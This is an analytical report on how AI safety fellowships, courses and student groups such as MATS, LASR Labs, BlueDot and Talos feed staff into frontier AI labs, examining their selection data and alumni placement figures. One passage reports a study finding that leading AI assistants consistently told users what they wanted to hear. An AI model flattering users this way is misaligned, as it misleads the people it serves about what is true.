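# AI safety fellowships and student groups as a source of staff for frontier AI labs

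## What the programs are and how they can lead to a lab job

AI safety fellowships are funded programs in which people spend weeks or months researching the risks of advanced AI under a mentor who works in the field. Introductory courses and university student groups prepare people for the fellowships. These programs have emerged since about 2021, and some of their alumni now work at frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Others work at nonprofits, universities or government bodies, do independent research, or have left the field.

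The people who run these programs worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than the people supervising it. They think failure could be catastrophic and that too few researchers are working on the problem. MATS (2026), a research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, calls it one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. Requests from mentors are some evidence of demand. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS expected to admit 80 fellows, but 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223. This evidence is weaker than it looks because MATS pays the fellows, so a mentor who asks for three is not offering three jobs.

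### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work includes alignment research, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and safeguards against misuse. Capabilities work aims mainly to make models more powerful, for instance through pretraining, the long first phase of training on huge amounts of text, or through general reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Both require writing Python and running machine-learning experiments quickly, so someone who can do one can often do the other.

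Some jobs are hard to put on either side. For example, an engineer might work on training from human feedback, where raters compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model a much better product. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features, among its fellows' research, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, which found that five leading AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear, probably in part because raters liked it. An engineer who fixes that makes the model both more honest and easier to sell.

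People usually count anyone on a frontier lab's safety team, a group whose stated job is to make models safe, as doing safety work. This rule is easy to apply, but it is based on the team's purpose, and the effects of its work may be different. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS, gives a reason to expect a large gap between the two. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he says the strategy that draws the most money and people in AI safety is to build AI systems that speed up alignment research more than they speed up capabilities research. Whether a given AI research assistant does that depends a lot on who uses it.

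### Four kinds of program

Introductory courses last from a few days to a few months, are usually part-time, and don't pay participants. The best known are run by BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches technical AI safety and AI governance. Course organizers mostly hope that participants will go on to a fellowship, and the fellowships rely on the courses for basic preparation. MATS's ideal applicant for summer 2026 knew as much as someone who had finished a BlueDot course. SERI (2022), which ran MATS in its early days, asked for the equivalent of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an earlier introductory course. Many people then go on to technical boot camps such as ARENA and ML4Good, or to SPAR, which pairs beginners with research mentors. MATS recommends all of these to applicants who want to improve their chances.

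University groups are student organizations that teach AI safety, typically through reading groups during term, and help members find work in the field. Members are unpaid. Groups hope members will go on to a course, a fellowship or a first job, so they are the program furthest removed from a lab job, and their effect on who works at the labs is the hardest to trace.

Independent research fellowships are full-time and paid, and no frontier lab runs them. The main example is MATS, whose core program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it pays $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and covers travel, housing and weekday meals. Each fellow also gets $24,000 of computing. In summer 2026, the stipend was $15,000 and the computing budget was $12,000. MATS has described its purpose as enabling fellows to work on AI safety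 at existing organizations or to found new ones. Those existing organizations include small nonprofits as well as labs.

Some labs run and fund their own fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week to fellows starting from July 2026, more than twice the MATS rate, but listed no free housing. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Anthropic says in its posting that it is looking for people who would be interested in a full-time role at the company, but it does not promise anyone an offer.

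### How MATS grew

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a program on threats to humanity's survival. MATS then stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". SERI wanted more people working on alignment theory, and the researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. MATS is now an independent charity, with Kidd as chief executive and Christian Smith as chief operating officer.

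MATS's first full-scale cohort, *Summer 2022*, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. *Summer 2025* had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and the *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That lowers the ratio from more than four fellows per mentor to just over one. Since the trial, 631 researchers have taken part.

Getting into MATS became much harder over the same period. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment from MATS in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS also accepted all mentors in summer 2022 but only 27% for the winter 2026 program. Through its choice of mentors, MATS strongly influences which employers its fellows get to know.

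MATS now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security", and theory has become a minority choice among applicants. In summer 2026, 1,683 applicants chose the empirical track, which involves experiments on actual models, and 687 chose theory (they could choose several tracks). The shift toward experiments probably makes alumni more employable at labs than the alignment theorists of 2021 would have been.

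### From application to job offer

The most detailed numbers on how MATS selects people come from an analysis dated May 10, 2026, which draws on MATS's internal application records but names no author or publisher. It deserves some caution for that reason. Its totals do fit what MATS publishes under its own name, since MATS says it takes about 4–7% of applicants and the analysis implies 5.7%. The counts below, for summer 2026, are from its page *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

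| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

Elsewhere the analysis says that about 600 people reached the mentors. That is probably the empirical track alone, where 638 did.

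Applicants first sent in their background and short written answers. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below the bar, and language models then scored the rest against rubrics. For the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Mentors then read the applications to their own streams (a stream is one mentor or a few with a shared research agenda), set tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. They left 615 of the 804 applicants who reached this stage unranked. In the current version of the process, a matching procedure combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own and sends each successful person a single offer.

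A MATS fellow has already been through something like a hiring round, and in many streams the person who assessed them works at a lab. Contact with lab staff can be close, as in the summer 2026 "megastream". In its opening days, Anthropic ran a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other groups pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out and then gave their preferences. From the second week, the researcher who had pitched a project became its main mentor, met the fellow weekly and made the key decisions. Projects usually produced a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* program, the equivalent group is called the "Anthropic Stream".

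After the core program, fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months on MATS funding. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, and around three-quarters of fellows continue. By the end, a mentor who works at a lab may have watched a fellow work for more than a year and learned much more about them than an interview could show. The mentor can recommend the fellow to colleagues or write a reference for a job elsewhere. MATS says that people from the megastream "often" end up at places like Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, but gives no figure.

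MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. In the same unsigned analysis, 32 of them credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The survey was opt-in and, according to the analysis, leans towards successful alumni. Still, alumni seem to value the program about as much for making their ability visible as for improving it.

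Selection is also noisier than the long application process suggests. Across three earlier cohorts, what people put in their applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated them. A standard coding test predicted who got in but was almost no use in predicting who then did well. These relationships are weak partly because mentors rate only the people MATS admitted, who resemble one another on paper. Still, the results suggest that many of the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would have done about as well as some who got places. Applicants who narrowly missed a place are the natural group to compare with fellows to measure what a fellowship adds.

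Hubinger's fellows took very different paths. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, when he mentored Johannes Treutlein in 2022, and he later joined Anthropic. Treutlein started a PhD at Berkeley and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. Nina Panickssery, a 2023 fellow, published a prize-winning paper from her project, joined Anthropic as a research scientist and now mentors fellows herself. Marius Hobbhahn went on to run Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland to run Timaeus, both safety research organizations outside the labs. MATS picked these profiles to attract applicants, so we can't infer from them how common each path is.

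### Where alumni can end up

There are seven destinations worth keeping apart:

- Lab safety team: a group at a frontier lab whose stated job is to make models safe.
- Other lab job: anything else at a frontier lab, from pretraining to product, sales or policy.
- Nonprofit: a research, policy or grantmaking organization such as Redwood Research or METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.
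- Independent research: safety research on grants or savings, with no employer.
- Academia: a PhD, postdoc or faculty post, for example at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.
- Government: a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute.
- Outside the field: work with no particular connection to AI safety.

Small safety companies such as Goodfire, an interpretability startup, fit none of these categories neatly. They are closest to the nonprofits, since they do safety research and are not frontier labs. A bigger problem is that programs tend to combine several destinations in one figure. The 75% of alumni that MATS reports as working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security" can include someone on an Anthropic safety team, a civil servant in London and a doctoral student.

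That is consistent with three rival accounts of what the programs mainly do. One is that they supply staff to the labs' safety teams. The MATS process makes this plausible, because safety researchers at labs choose the fellows, supervise safety projects and then have vacancies of their own to fill.

The programs also supply staff for the labs' wider workforce. A fellow who can run experiments on language models is useful to nearly every technical team, and people can change teams once a lab has hired them. The labs' own fellowships have also expanded beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a September 2026 notice to engineering students, lists fellows in reinforcement learning and in machine-learning systems and performance alongside safety fellows.

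The remaining possibility is that most alumni work outside the labs. MATS names 28 organizations and academic groups that have taken on its alumni, and only four of them (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI) are frontier labs. But this counts employers rather than alumni, and one fast-growing lab can hire as many people as a dozen small nonprofits.

The accounts could each be right about a different program, or about the same program in different years. They also depend on when participants are counted. Treutlein would have counted as being in academia in 2023 and on a lab safety team a year later.

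## MATS's surveys of its own alumni

MATS has surveyed former fellows about their work at least three times. It surveyed people from its first four programs for an analysis published in 2024. It followed up in late 2024 with fellows who had stayed on for extra months of research, and surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. Each survey reached different people and categorized their jobs differently. Only the 2024 analysis separates safety work from capabilities work in a usable way, and none of the surveys gives a reliable estimate of the share of alumni at frontier labs.

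### The 2024 survey

MATS's 2024 alumni impact analysis covered the first four programs, starting with the trial in late 2021. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% (35 people) said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (control means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned). Another 29% (21 people) were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% (one person) were working or interning on AI capabilities. The remaining 15 or so fell outside all three groups.

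MATS added an erratum to the analysis, and the capabilities count needs the most care. The headline figure of 1.4% is one person out of 72, but three people were listed under capabilities, and two of them gave their work as pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is among the clearest cases of capabilities work. If all three people belong in the category, its share is 4.2%, which is still small but three times the headline figure.

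The 78% in safety work that people usually quote combines the 29% of respondents who were independent researchers with the just under half who had a safety job or internship. Some independent researchers are between jobs or trying to get one. People can do independent research without being hired, so the 29% is weak evidence that employers want MATS alumni.

Even that half is hard to connect to the labs, because the category also covers nonprofits and public bodies and counts interns alongside permanent staff. Respondents also chose the label themselves, and a job such as training models on human feedback could go under either heading. So the survey supports the claim that most respondents saw their work as safety work, but it doesn't show how many were on a lab's safety team.

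### What the missing answers could change

Seventy-two people answered, a 46% response rate, so there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. Each category's share of all alumni would be lowest if none of those 85 belonged to it and highest if all of them did.

| Answer | Share of respondents | People | Lowest share of all alumni | Highest share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
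| Working or interning on alignment or control | 49% | 35 | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 29% | 21 | 13% | 68% |
| Either of these | 78% | 56 | 36% | 90% |
| Working or interning on capabilities | 1.4% | 1 | 1% | 55% |

Every range is 54 percentage points wide because 54% of the alumni did not answer. With three people in capabilities instead of one, the range for that group becomes 2% to 56%.

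Both extremes are very unlikely. The safety share would be 90% only if everyone who didn't answer the survey were in the field, and 36% only if none of them were, even though MATS had picked them for their interest in alignment and trained them in it.

I expect the true share is somewhat below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it. If the alumni who didn't respond were half as likely as the respondents to be doing safety work, about 33 of them were doing it, and the overall share was 57%. If they were nearly as likely, the overall share was in the seventies. Alumni with demanding new jobs at labs may also ignore a survey, whichever team they are on, which would make the 78% figure too low. But this effect would have to be strong to push the overall share above 78%.

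MATS's own later figures also point to the upper half of the range. In *Apply to MATS 9.0*, the call for applications for the program that started in early 2026, MATS put the share of pre-2025 graduates working on AI safety or security at 80%. That group includes everyone the 2024 survey covered, but also later cohorts, and MATS has an interest in reporting a high number when recruiting, so the figure is only a consistency check.

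For capabilities, the bottom of the range is much more plausible than the top, but the headline 1.4% is probably too low. The survey found 56 people in safety for each person in capabilities, or 19 if three people were in capabilities. The ratio is about 8 to 1 in MATS's career records, which follow alumni over a longer period. With a safety share of 80%, that ratio would put about 10% of alumni in capabilities work. That is about 16 people out of 157, while the survey found one or three. Some of the difference could be people who changed jobs after 2024, and some could be people who already worked in capabilities but were reluctant to tell a safety charity.

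### Fellows who stayed on in spring 2024

The 2024 survey sorted respondents into a few broad categories. MATS's follow-up of one extension group is much smaller but gives more detail on what people were aiming for and what they got.

The extension ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024, after the winter program. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had secured their own funding. That funding generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two funders of AI safety work. About 45% of the fellows worked from a shared AI safety office in London, about as many worked remotely, and the rest worked from an office in Berkeley.

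Eighteen of the 36 answered a follow-up about five months after the extension ended, and MATS dated the data to early December 2024. Eleven of them (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job. MATS's breakdown by destination was:

- Independent research: 33%, or six people.
- A PhD: 22%, or four people.
- No employment found: 17%, or three people.
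- A technical safety organization: 6%, or one person.
- Building skills in industry, outside AI safety: 6%, or one person.

This adds up to 15. One of the others had co-founded a safety organization, Decode Research. MATS also mentions one person who had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety. Elsewhere it says that about 17% found work at established organizations, which is three people. It probably counted the lab hire, and perhaps the person in industry, along with the one at a safety organization.

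Even if the 11 full-time safety workers behind the 61% figure included the co-founder and all three people at established organizations, the other seven would have to be independent researchers or doctoral students. So five months on, most of those "working full-time on AI safety" had a grant or a PhD place.

MATS says that most of the fellows had aimed to join a frontier lab, but it found "no clear successes" among those who had. Several tried and failed, and at least one of them was unemployed at the follow-up. The one fellow who did get into a lab was not working on safety. Some fellows with other goals achieved them. Two who had put a PhD first were doing one, and the co-founder of Decode Research had planned to start an organization.

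Sixteen fellows answered the survey MATS ran at the end of the extension. About 43% gave joining an existing safety organization as their first choice, and about 56% gave it as their second. That category also included technical roles in capabilities and general engineering. At least 60% worried that they might lack the experience for technical jobs, such as the three to five years of engineering that top labs asked for. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas or location. MATS pointed to the gap between the number of safety positions and the number of researchers who wanted them, and described alumni unemployment as a partial failure of its own process for helping people leave the program.

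If all 18 fellows had been aiming for a lab's safety team and each had a 15% chance of getting there, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. So the result rules out a high success rate for these fellows in 2024 but is compatible with a modest one. The outcomes of the other 18 fellows are unknown, so the share of the whole group working full-time on safety could be anywhere between 31% and 81%.

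The group may also have been missing the people most likely to go straight to a lab, since a fellow who received a lab offer at the end of the winter program had little reason to stay for the extension. MATS noted that careers take longer than five months to settle, and Treutlein, for example, went to Anthropic two years after his fellowship. The finding is best read as applying only to the first year. In 2024, even fellows whom mentors had endorsed for more research did not generally move straight into a safety job at a lab.

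### The 2025 survey and its "frontier lab" column

A table in the unsigned May 2026 analysis of MATS selection data seems to show the opposite. It uses the survey from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 replies, and covers the 106 respondents whose latest program was the fourth or later, because the analysis had application data only for those. Two of its columns give the shares of respondents at an "AI safety org" and at a "frontier lab". The counts below are calculated from its percentages. MATS uses a program number ending in .1 for the extension of the preceding program.

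| Latest program | Respondents | Marked "AI safety org" | Marked "frontier lab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (summer 2023) | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 5.0 (winter 2023–24) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 5.1 (extension) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 6.1 (extension) | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 7.1 (extension) | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 8.1 (extension) | 18 | 17 | 18 |
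| All | 106 | 101 | 86 |

The apparent finding that 81% of the MATS alumni who responded worked at frontier labs is almost certainly wrong.

The bottom rows show this. The summer 2025 program and the survey overlapped, and the extension that follows a program lasts 6 to 12 months. The 18 people in the 8.1 row were therefore MATS fellows when they answered, or about to start their extension, and MATS was paying them. Yet all 18 are counted as being at a frontier lab, as are 13 of the 15 people whose latest program was the summer one. Together, these two rows make up almost a third of the sample. A few fellows might already have had a lab job lined up, but not all 18 could have.

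The 5.1 row is also hard to believe. Of the 18 people from that extension who answered in December 2024, MATS knew of one who had joined a lab. In the 2025 table, all four respondents from the extension are at labs. Four people could have moved to labs in the meantime, and people with good news are more likely to answer surveys, so this check is weaker than the one on timing.

The column could have gone wrong in a few ways. One is overlap between the categories, which clearly exists. Of the 106 respondents, 101 count as being at a safety organization and 86 at a lab, so at least 81 must be in both. That could happen if respondents on a lab's safety team ticked both boxes. Overlap can explain why the two columns add up to far more than 100%, but it doesn't lower the 86. If it were the only problem, four out of five respondents really would be at labs.

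Missing answers don't explain it either. According to the method note, the analysis treated blanks as "no", which would make the column too low.

Another possibility is that the column records something other than an employer. Many MATS mentors work at labs, so MATS's data might associate a fellow in an Anthropic researcher's stream with a frontier lab, or the fellow might have reported that association in the survey. This would fit the extension fellows, who were still working with their mentors. However, the method note describes the variable as the respondent's own report of their current type of employer (AI safety, frontier, government or academia).

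I think the remaining explanation, a coding error, is the most likely, though the published numbers aren't enough to prove it. MATS lists several similar problems in its analysis, including a form that swapped two panels of answers and a software bug that would have left some columns empty without warning if nobody had caught it. The error is probably only in the employer columns, because the rest of the table looks plausible. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had published something since MATS, and the share is lowest for the most recent fellows, as expected. All four people from the 5.1 extension had received funding after MATS, which fits with the requirement that fellows in that extension find their own.

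The written conclusions of the same analysis don't match the column either. They put the share of respondents working at an AI safety nonprofit or for-profit at 50% to 80% or more in each cohort, while the table has at least 83% at a safety organization in every cohort. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* concludes that most respondents work at AI safety organizations. It was written with the table available but doesn't mention frontier labs, even though 81% at frontier labs would have been by far the most striking result in the table.

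For these reasons, neither the 81% nor the percentages for individual cohorts are suitable as placement figures. The 95% at an "AI safety org" has the same problem, because it includes all 15 respondents from the summer 2025 program, who may have counted MATS as their employer.

Even if the column were corrected, it would still describe a selected group. If MATS invited all of the 450 or so researchers it counted at the time, 123 answers is a response rate of about 27%. With no answers from the rest, the possible range for any share of all alumni is 73 percentage points wide, compared with 54 in 2024. For example, if 78% of the 123 had been in safety work, as in the earlier survey, the share of all alumni could be anything from 21% to 94%. The analysis recommends treating the survey as an upper bound on how well alumni do, which seems right.

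The funding column may be the most useful part of the table for tracing careers. Of the 43 respondents from the 4.0 to 6.1 programs, 33 (77%) had received funding after MATS, compared with 25% of the 63 from more recent programs. Part of the difference is that earlier alumni have had more time to get funding, and part is that fellows had to raise their own money for the early extensions. Still, the difference suggests that a period of grant-funded research was a normal step for alumni of 2023 and 2024, even those who later found an employer. This fits MATS's two earlier surveys, which found 29% and 33% in independent research.

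### The 80% figure and the missing update

Applicants and funders are most likely to see MATS's figure that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, which MATS has stated in slightly different ways. *Apply to MATS 9.0* gives the figure for alumni who graduated before 2025, with more than 200 of them at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and others. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives it as "about 80% of alumni", with a total of 446 fellows and no cutoff year in the sentence. The cutoff matters because people who finished a few months earlier may still be on an extension, and it's unclear whether that counts as working in AI safety.

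The list of employers gives another reason to doubt the 81%. It gives a combined total of "200+" alumni at three frontier labs, a government body, a think tank and several nonprofits. If four out of five alumni were at labs, the labs would employ about 360 of the 450 researchers MATS had then counted. The comparison is rough, since the 200 covers only people who finished before 2025, but the gap is large. The list does show that a good number of alumni reach employers that are hard to get into. MATS doesn't say there how many of the 200 are at the three labs, or on which teams.

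The 80% is close to the 78% from 2024, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't establish that the share held steady as MATS grew. The 78% came from people describing their own work, and more than a third of them were independent researchers. If the 80% includes fewer independent researchers and more people with jobs, alumni are doing considerably better than before.

MATS said in 2026 that it was working on a new impact analysis, but it does not appear to have published one by early October 2026. The 2024 survey is therefore still the most recent one from MATS with both a stated response rate and separate figures for safety jobs, independent research and capabilities work. All its respondents had finished the program before MATS's largest cohorts began and before the 2024 extension fellows looked for lab jobs.

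Ryan Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but has not published them. These may provide better evidence. A new analysis of who staffs the labs would need to record employer and team separately, with the date of each.

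## Placement figures published by other programs

Programs other than MATS tend to publish a single percentage for their alumni, often in a call for applications or an appeal to donors. These percentages range from 25% to 90%. Each program decides what counts as success, so a higher percentage doesn't mean that a larger share of its alumni work in AI safety, let alone at a lab.

Lab placement also depends on the type of program. Research programs like MATS teach skills that labs hire for, while policy programs prepare people for governments and think tanks. Labs have policy staff, so a policy fellow can still end up at one, but it's a less obvious next step.

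### Research programs

London AI Safety Research, or LASR Labs, is the program here most like MATS. Participants spend 13 weeks in London in teams of three or four, and each team writes a paper under an experienced supervisor. They get £15,000 plus food, flights and office space. In its call for the program starting in January 2027, LASR says that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". It doesn't say how many alumni there are, when it counted them or how it found out what they were doing.

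LASR's 90% could include someone who took a safety job and left after six months, since that person has "gone on to work" in the field, whereas MATS's 80% describes people working in it now. It's also unclear whether the 90% includes doctoral students. After giving the figure, LASR adds that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors or are doing safety research in a PhD. In an earlier call, LASR wrote that "many more" had continued with their supervisors, as if they were additional to the 90%. Only a tenth of alumni would then be left to draw them from, so the 90% probably includes at least some of them.

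LASR Labs also cited the 90% figure when recruiting for summer 2026. The share may have stayed the same as new cohorts graduated, or LASR may have reused an old figure.

OpenAI is the only frontier lab among the employers LASR names, and at least one alumnus joined the safety team there that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The other employers include the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Coefficient Giving. LASR doesn't say how many people went to each employer. Its participants meet lab staff in much the way MATS fellows do. Of the nine supervisors LASR names from its current and previous cohorts, four are affiliated with Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and three work at the UK AI Security Institute.

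One of the four, Callum McDougall of Google DeepMind, also founded ARENA, a four- to five-week boot camp in machine-learning engineering. For May and June 2026, ARENA scheduled an optional week on the basics, then a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning, testing language models and a final project. Much of this training would be as useful to a capabilities team as to a safety team.

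ARENA judges each run by four aims: finding strong participants, teaching them, connecting them with people in the field and speeding up their move into AI safety. The 29 people who attended in January and February 2026 rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 on average. This is good evidence that the boot camp is well run, but it doesn't show whether participants got jobs.

In its call for the same run, ARENA says its alumni have joined MATS, LASR and Pivotal (another research fellowship), become safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, or founded organizations. The list includes no frontier lab, but many of these alumni may still have been on their way to one. Someone who attends ARENA, then LASR, then MATS and finally joins Anthropic is a success for all three programs, so adding up the programs' alumni at labs would count some people several times.

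ML4Good, which comes even earlier in the path to a lab job, runs eight-day residential boot camps with all expenses paid and offers a technical track and a governance track. It asks participants to commit in advance to answering surveys after the boot camp, an easy way to avoid the nonresponse that weakens MATS's figures. In 2026 it published an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application. ML4Good says it reported the response rate, tried to estimate outcomes for people who didn't answer, and included all of the program's costs in its cost per outcome. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good wants to add one for its next cohort. Even with a perfect survey, it would be hard to tell how much eight days of teaching contributed to a lab job two years and several programs later.

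### BlueDot's two figures

BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role, or say how many graduates the figure covers or how it traced them. The figure could include lab jobs outside safety teams as well as on them, and jobs that have nothing to do with AI.

A much better figure exists for an older course. In 2022, two of BlueDot's staff, then at a Cambridge student-community organization, ran an alignment course that accepted 342 of 450 applicants. In early 2024 they checked every participant's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, and sent out a survey. They concluded that 123 of the 342, or 36%, were working more or less full-time on AI safety (BlueDot reports 37%).

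This count avoids some of the problems with the other programs' figures. The denominator is everyone accepted onto the course, including people who dropped out, so the share among those who finished was probably higher. The search could also find participants who ignored the survey. The organizers checked applications for people who were already working on AI safety and found 18. A program that doesn't subtract such people counts some who entered the field before joining it. Of the other 324 people, 105, or 32%, had entered the field within about two years.

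Eighty-five of the 105 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career.

The main weakness is how the organizers classified people. They looked for signs of work "motivated" by AI safety, so they had to judge people's reasons as well as their jobs. An engineer who joined a lab's general reinforcement learning team and blogged about alignment might have been counted. The organizers also didn't divide the 123 people by employer, so the count doesn't show how many worked at labs.

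### Policy programs

Talos, formerly Training for Good, runs a fellowship in European AI policy. About 50 people a year join an eight-week reading group and a week-long summit in Brussels. Talos then matches the top fellows with paid six-month placements at think tanks, governments and international organizations. Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, a fundraising appeal for its 2026 budget, says 58 of 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety.

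Talos gives both a numerator and a denominator, so its figure is easier to check than LASR's, but the denominator of 83 looks low. *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, an earlier funding appeal by Conrad, put the number of graduates at 66 and the yearly intake at 40 to 50. At that rate there should have been well over 83 graduates by the end of 2025, and Talos Network describes its alumni network as having more than 100 members. Talos may reasonably have left out people who had only just finished or were still on placements. If there were 100 alumni and none of the extra 17 had a qualifying role, the share would be 58%.

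Talos may also count some placements that it pays for itself. A fellow in a Talos-funded post at a think tank does contribute to AI policy, but the think tank may not have decided to hire them. Conrad, who was Talos's talent lead, says many placements turn into full-time jobs but doesn't say how many. He also set a goal of more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers by 2030. That is only about half of graduates, so either the goal was cautious or its definition of success was stricter than the one behind the 70% figure.

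The employers Talos names are the European Commission and its AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute, the OECD, national parliaments and think tanks such as RAND Europe, none of which is a lab. Policy leads from frontier AI companies have spoken to fellows or attended the Brussels summit, so fellows do meet people who could hire them. A job on a lab's policy team might count toward the 58, but readers couldn't tell from the figure.

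ERA is a fellowship in Cambridge for technical and policy researchers. Its *Alumni outcomes* gives a total of more than 200 fellows but no placement percentage. It names 27 alumni who work on reducing risks from frontier AI, none of them at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Eighteen are at nonprofits, think tanks and independent research organizations, including four at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Three are at the UK AI Security Institute and one is at its American counterpart. The other five are at Harvard, the Mila research institute in Montreal, the AI startup Conjecture, a startup investor and a magazine.

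If a tenth of ERA's alumni in the field worked at those three labs, a random selection of 27 names would have only about a 6% chance of including none of them. ERA chose the names deliberately, but an alumnus on Anthropic's alignment team would impress applicants, so ERA would probably have listed one if it had several to choose from. So lab jobs were probably uncommon among ERA alumni in the field when ERA drew up the list. The list is not recent, since it uses the name "US AI Safety Institute", which the US government dropped in 2025.

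The list also places Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dennis had studied climate change and AI policy, and at ERA she worked on what role the UN might play in governing AI. She then became a research scholar at the Centre, but according to ERA's profile of her, she has since moved to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, where she works on AI governance. Policy alumni, like technical alumni, may reach industry one or two jobs after the fellowship.

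Programs can also influence labs without supplying staff. A 2025 ERA fellow who worked on a project called *Deep Ignorance* says they focused on getting the research in front of people at frontier companies thanks to ERA's advisers and speakers.

### The figures side by side

| Program | Published figure | Out of | Date of the count | What counts | Are labs separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% | Not given | Not given | Having gone on to work in AI safety or security | No, but names one OpenAI team |
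| Talos | 58 people (70%) | 83 alumni | 2022–2025 | A role contributing directly to AI policy and safety | No, and names no lab |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 123 people (36%) | 342 accepted | Early 2024 | Roughly full-time work on AI safety | No |
| BlueDot, graduates in general | 25% | Not given | Six months after the course, year not given | An "impactful role", undefined | No |
| ERA | 27 people named, no percentage | More than 200 fellows | Not given | Work on reducing risks from frontier AI | Employers named, none a frontier lab |

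The programs differ too much in selection and training for the second column to serve as a ranking. LASR selects people who want to join a technical safety team within a year and trains them full-time for three months. BlueDot's 2022 course accepted three-quarters of its applicants at a cost of £440 each, and some of them had no plans to work in AI safety. A cheap course with a large intake can bring more people into the field even if a lower percentage of its participants enter it.

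A six-month limit on counting placements is a fair test of a fellowship that aims to lead straight to a job, but it will miss many of the successes of an introductory course, which is only a first step.

### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts participants into small teams that work on research projects. Its organizers went further than any other program's in letting outsiders judge the results. They commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to assess the camp's impact. They said they had been too short of staff to do a proper follow-up study themselves and wanted to test their own beliefs about the camp.

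The organizers reported the preliminary findings in an appeal for money. They said that five donors had offered $7,000, that they needed another $21,000 to run even a minimal camp the following year, and that the program would probably end without it. The edition then under way had 130 participants on 26 projects.

Arb's preliminary estimate was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher per $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. An audit of training programs puts the camp's yearly budget at $60,000 to $300,000, which would mean 2 to 25 new researchers a year. If the edition with 130 participants had cost $300,000, it would have produced 10 to 25 researchers, or 8% to 19% of participants. The share would be much lower for a camp with a budget near the bottom of the range. These conversions are rough because they apply one cost estimate to budgets from different years.

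Deciding who counts as a new researcher is difficult. Arb looked at people whose involvement in AI safety research increased sharply after the camp, but noted that the camp attracts people already interested in the subject, so some of these people might have become more involved anyway. If half of them would have, the cost of each additional researcher would double, to between $24,000 and $60,000.

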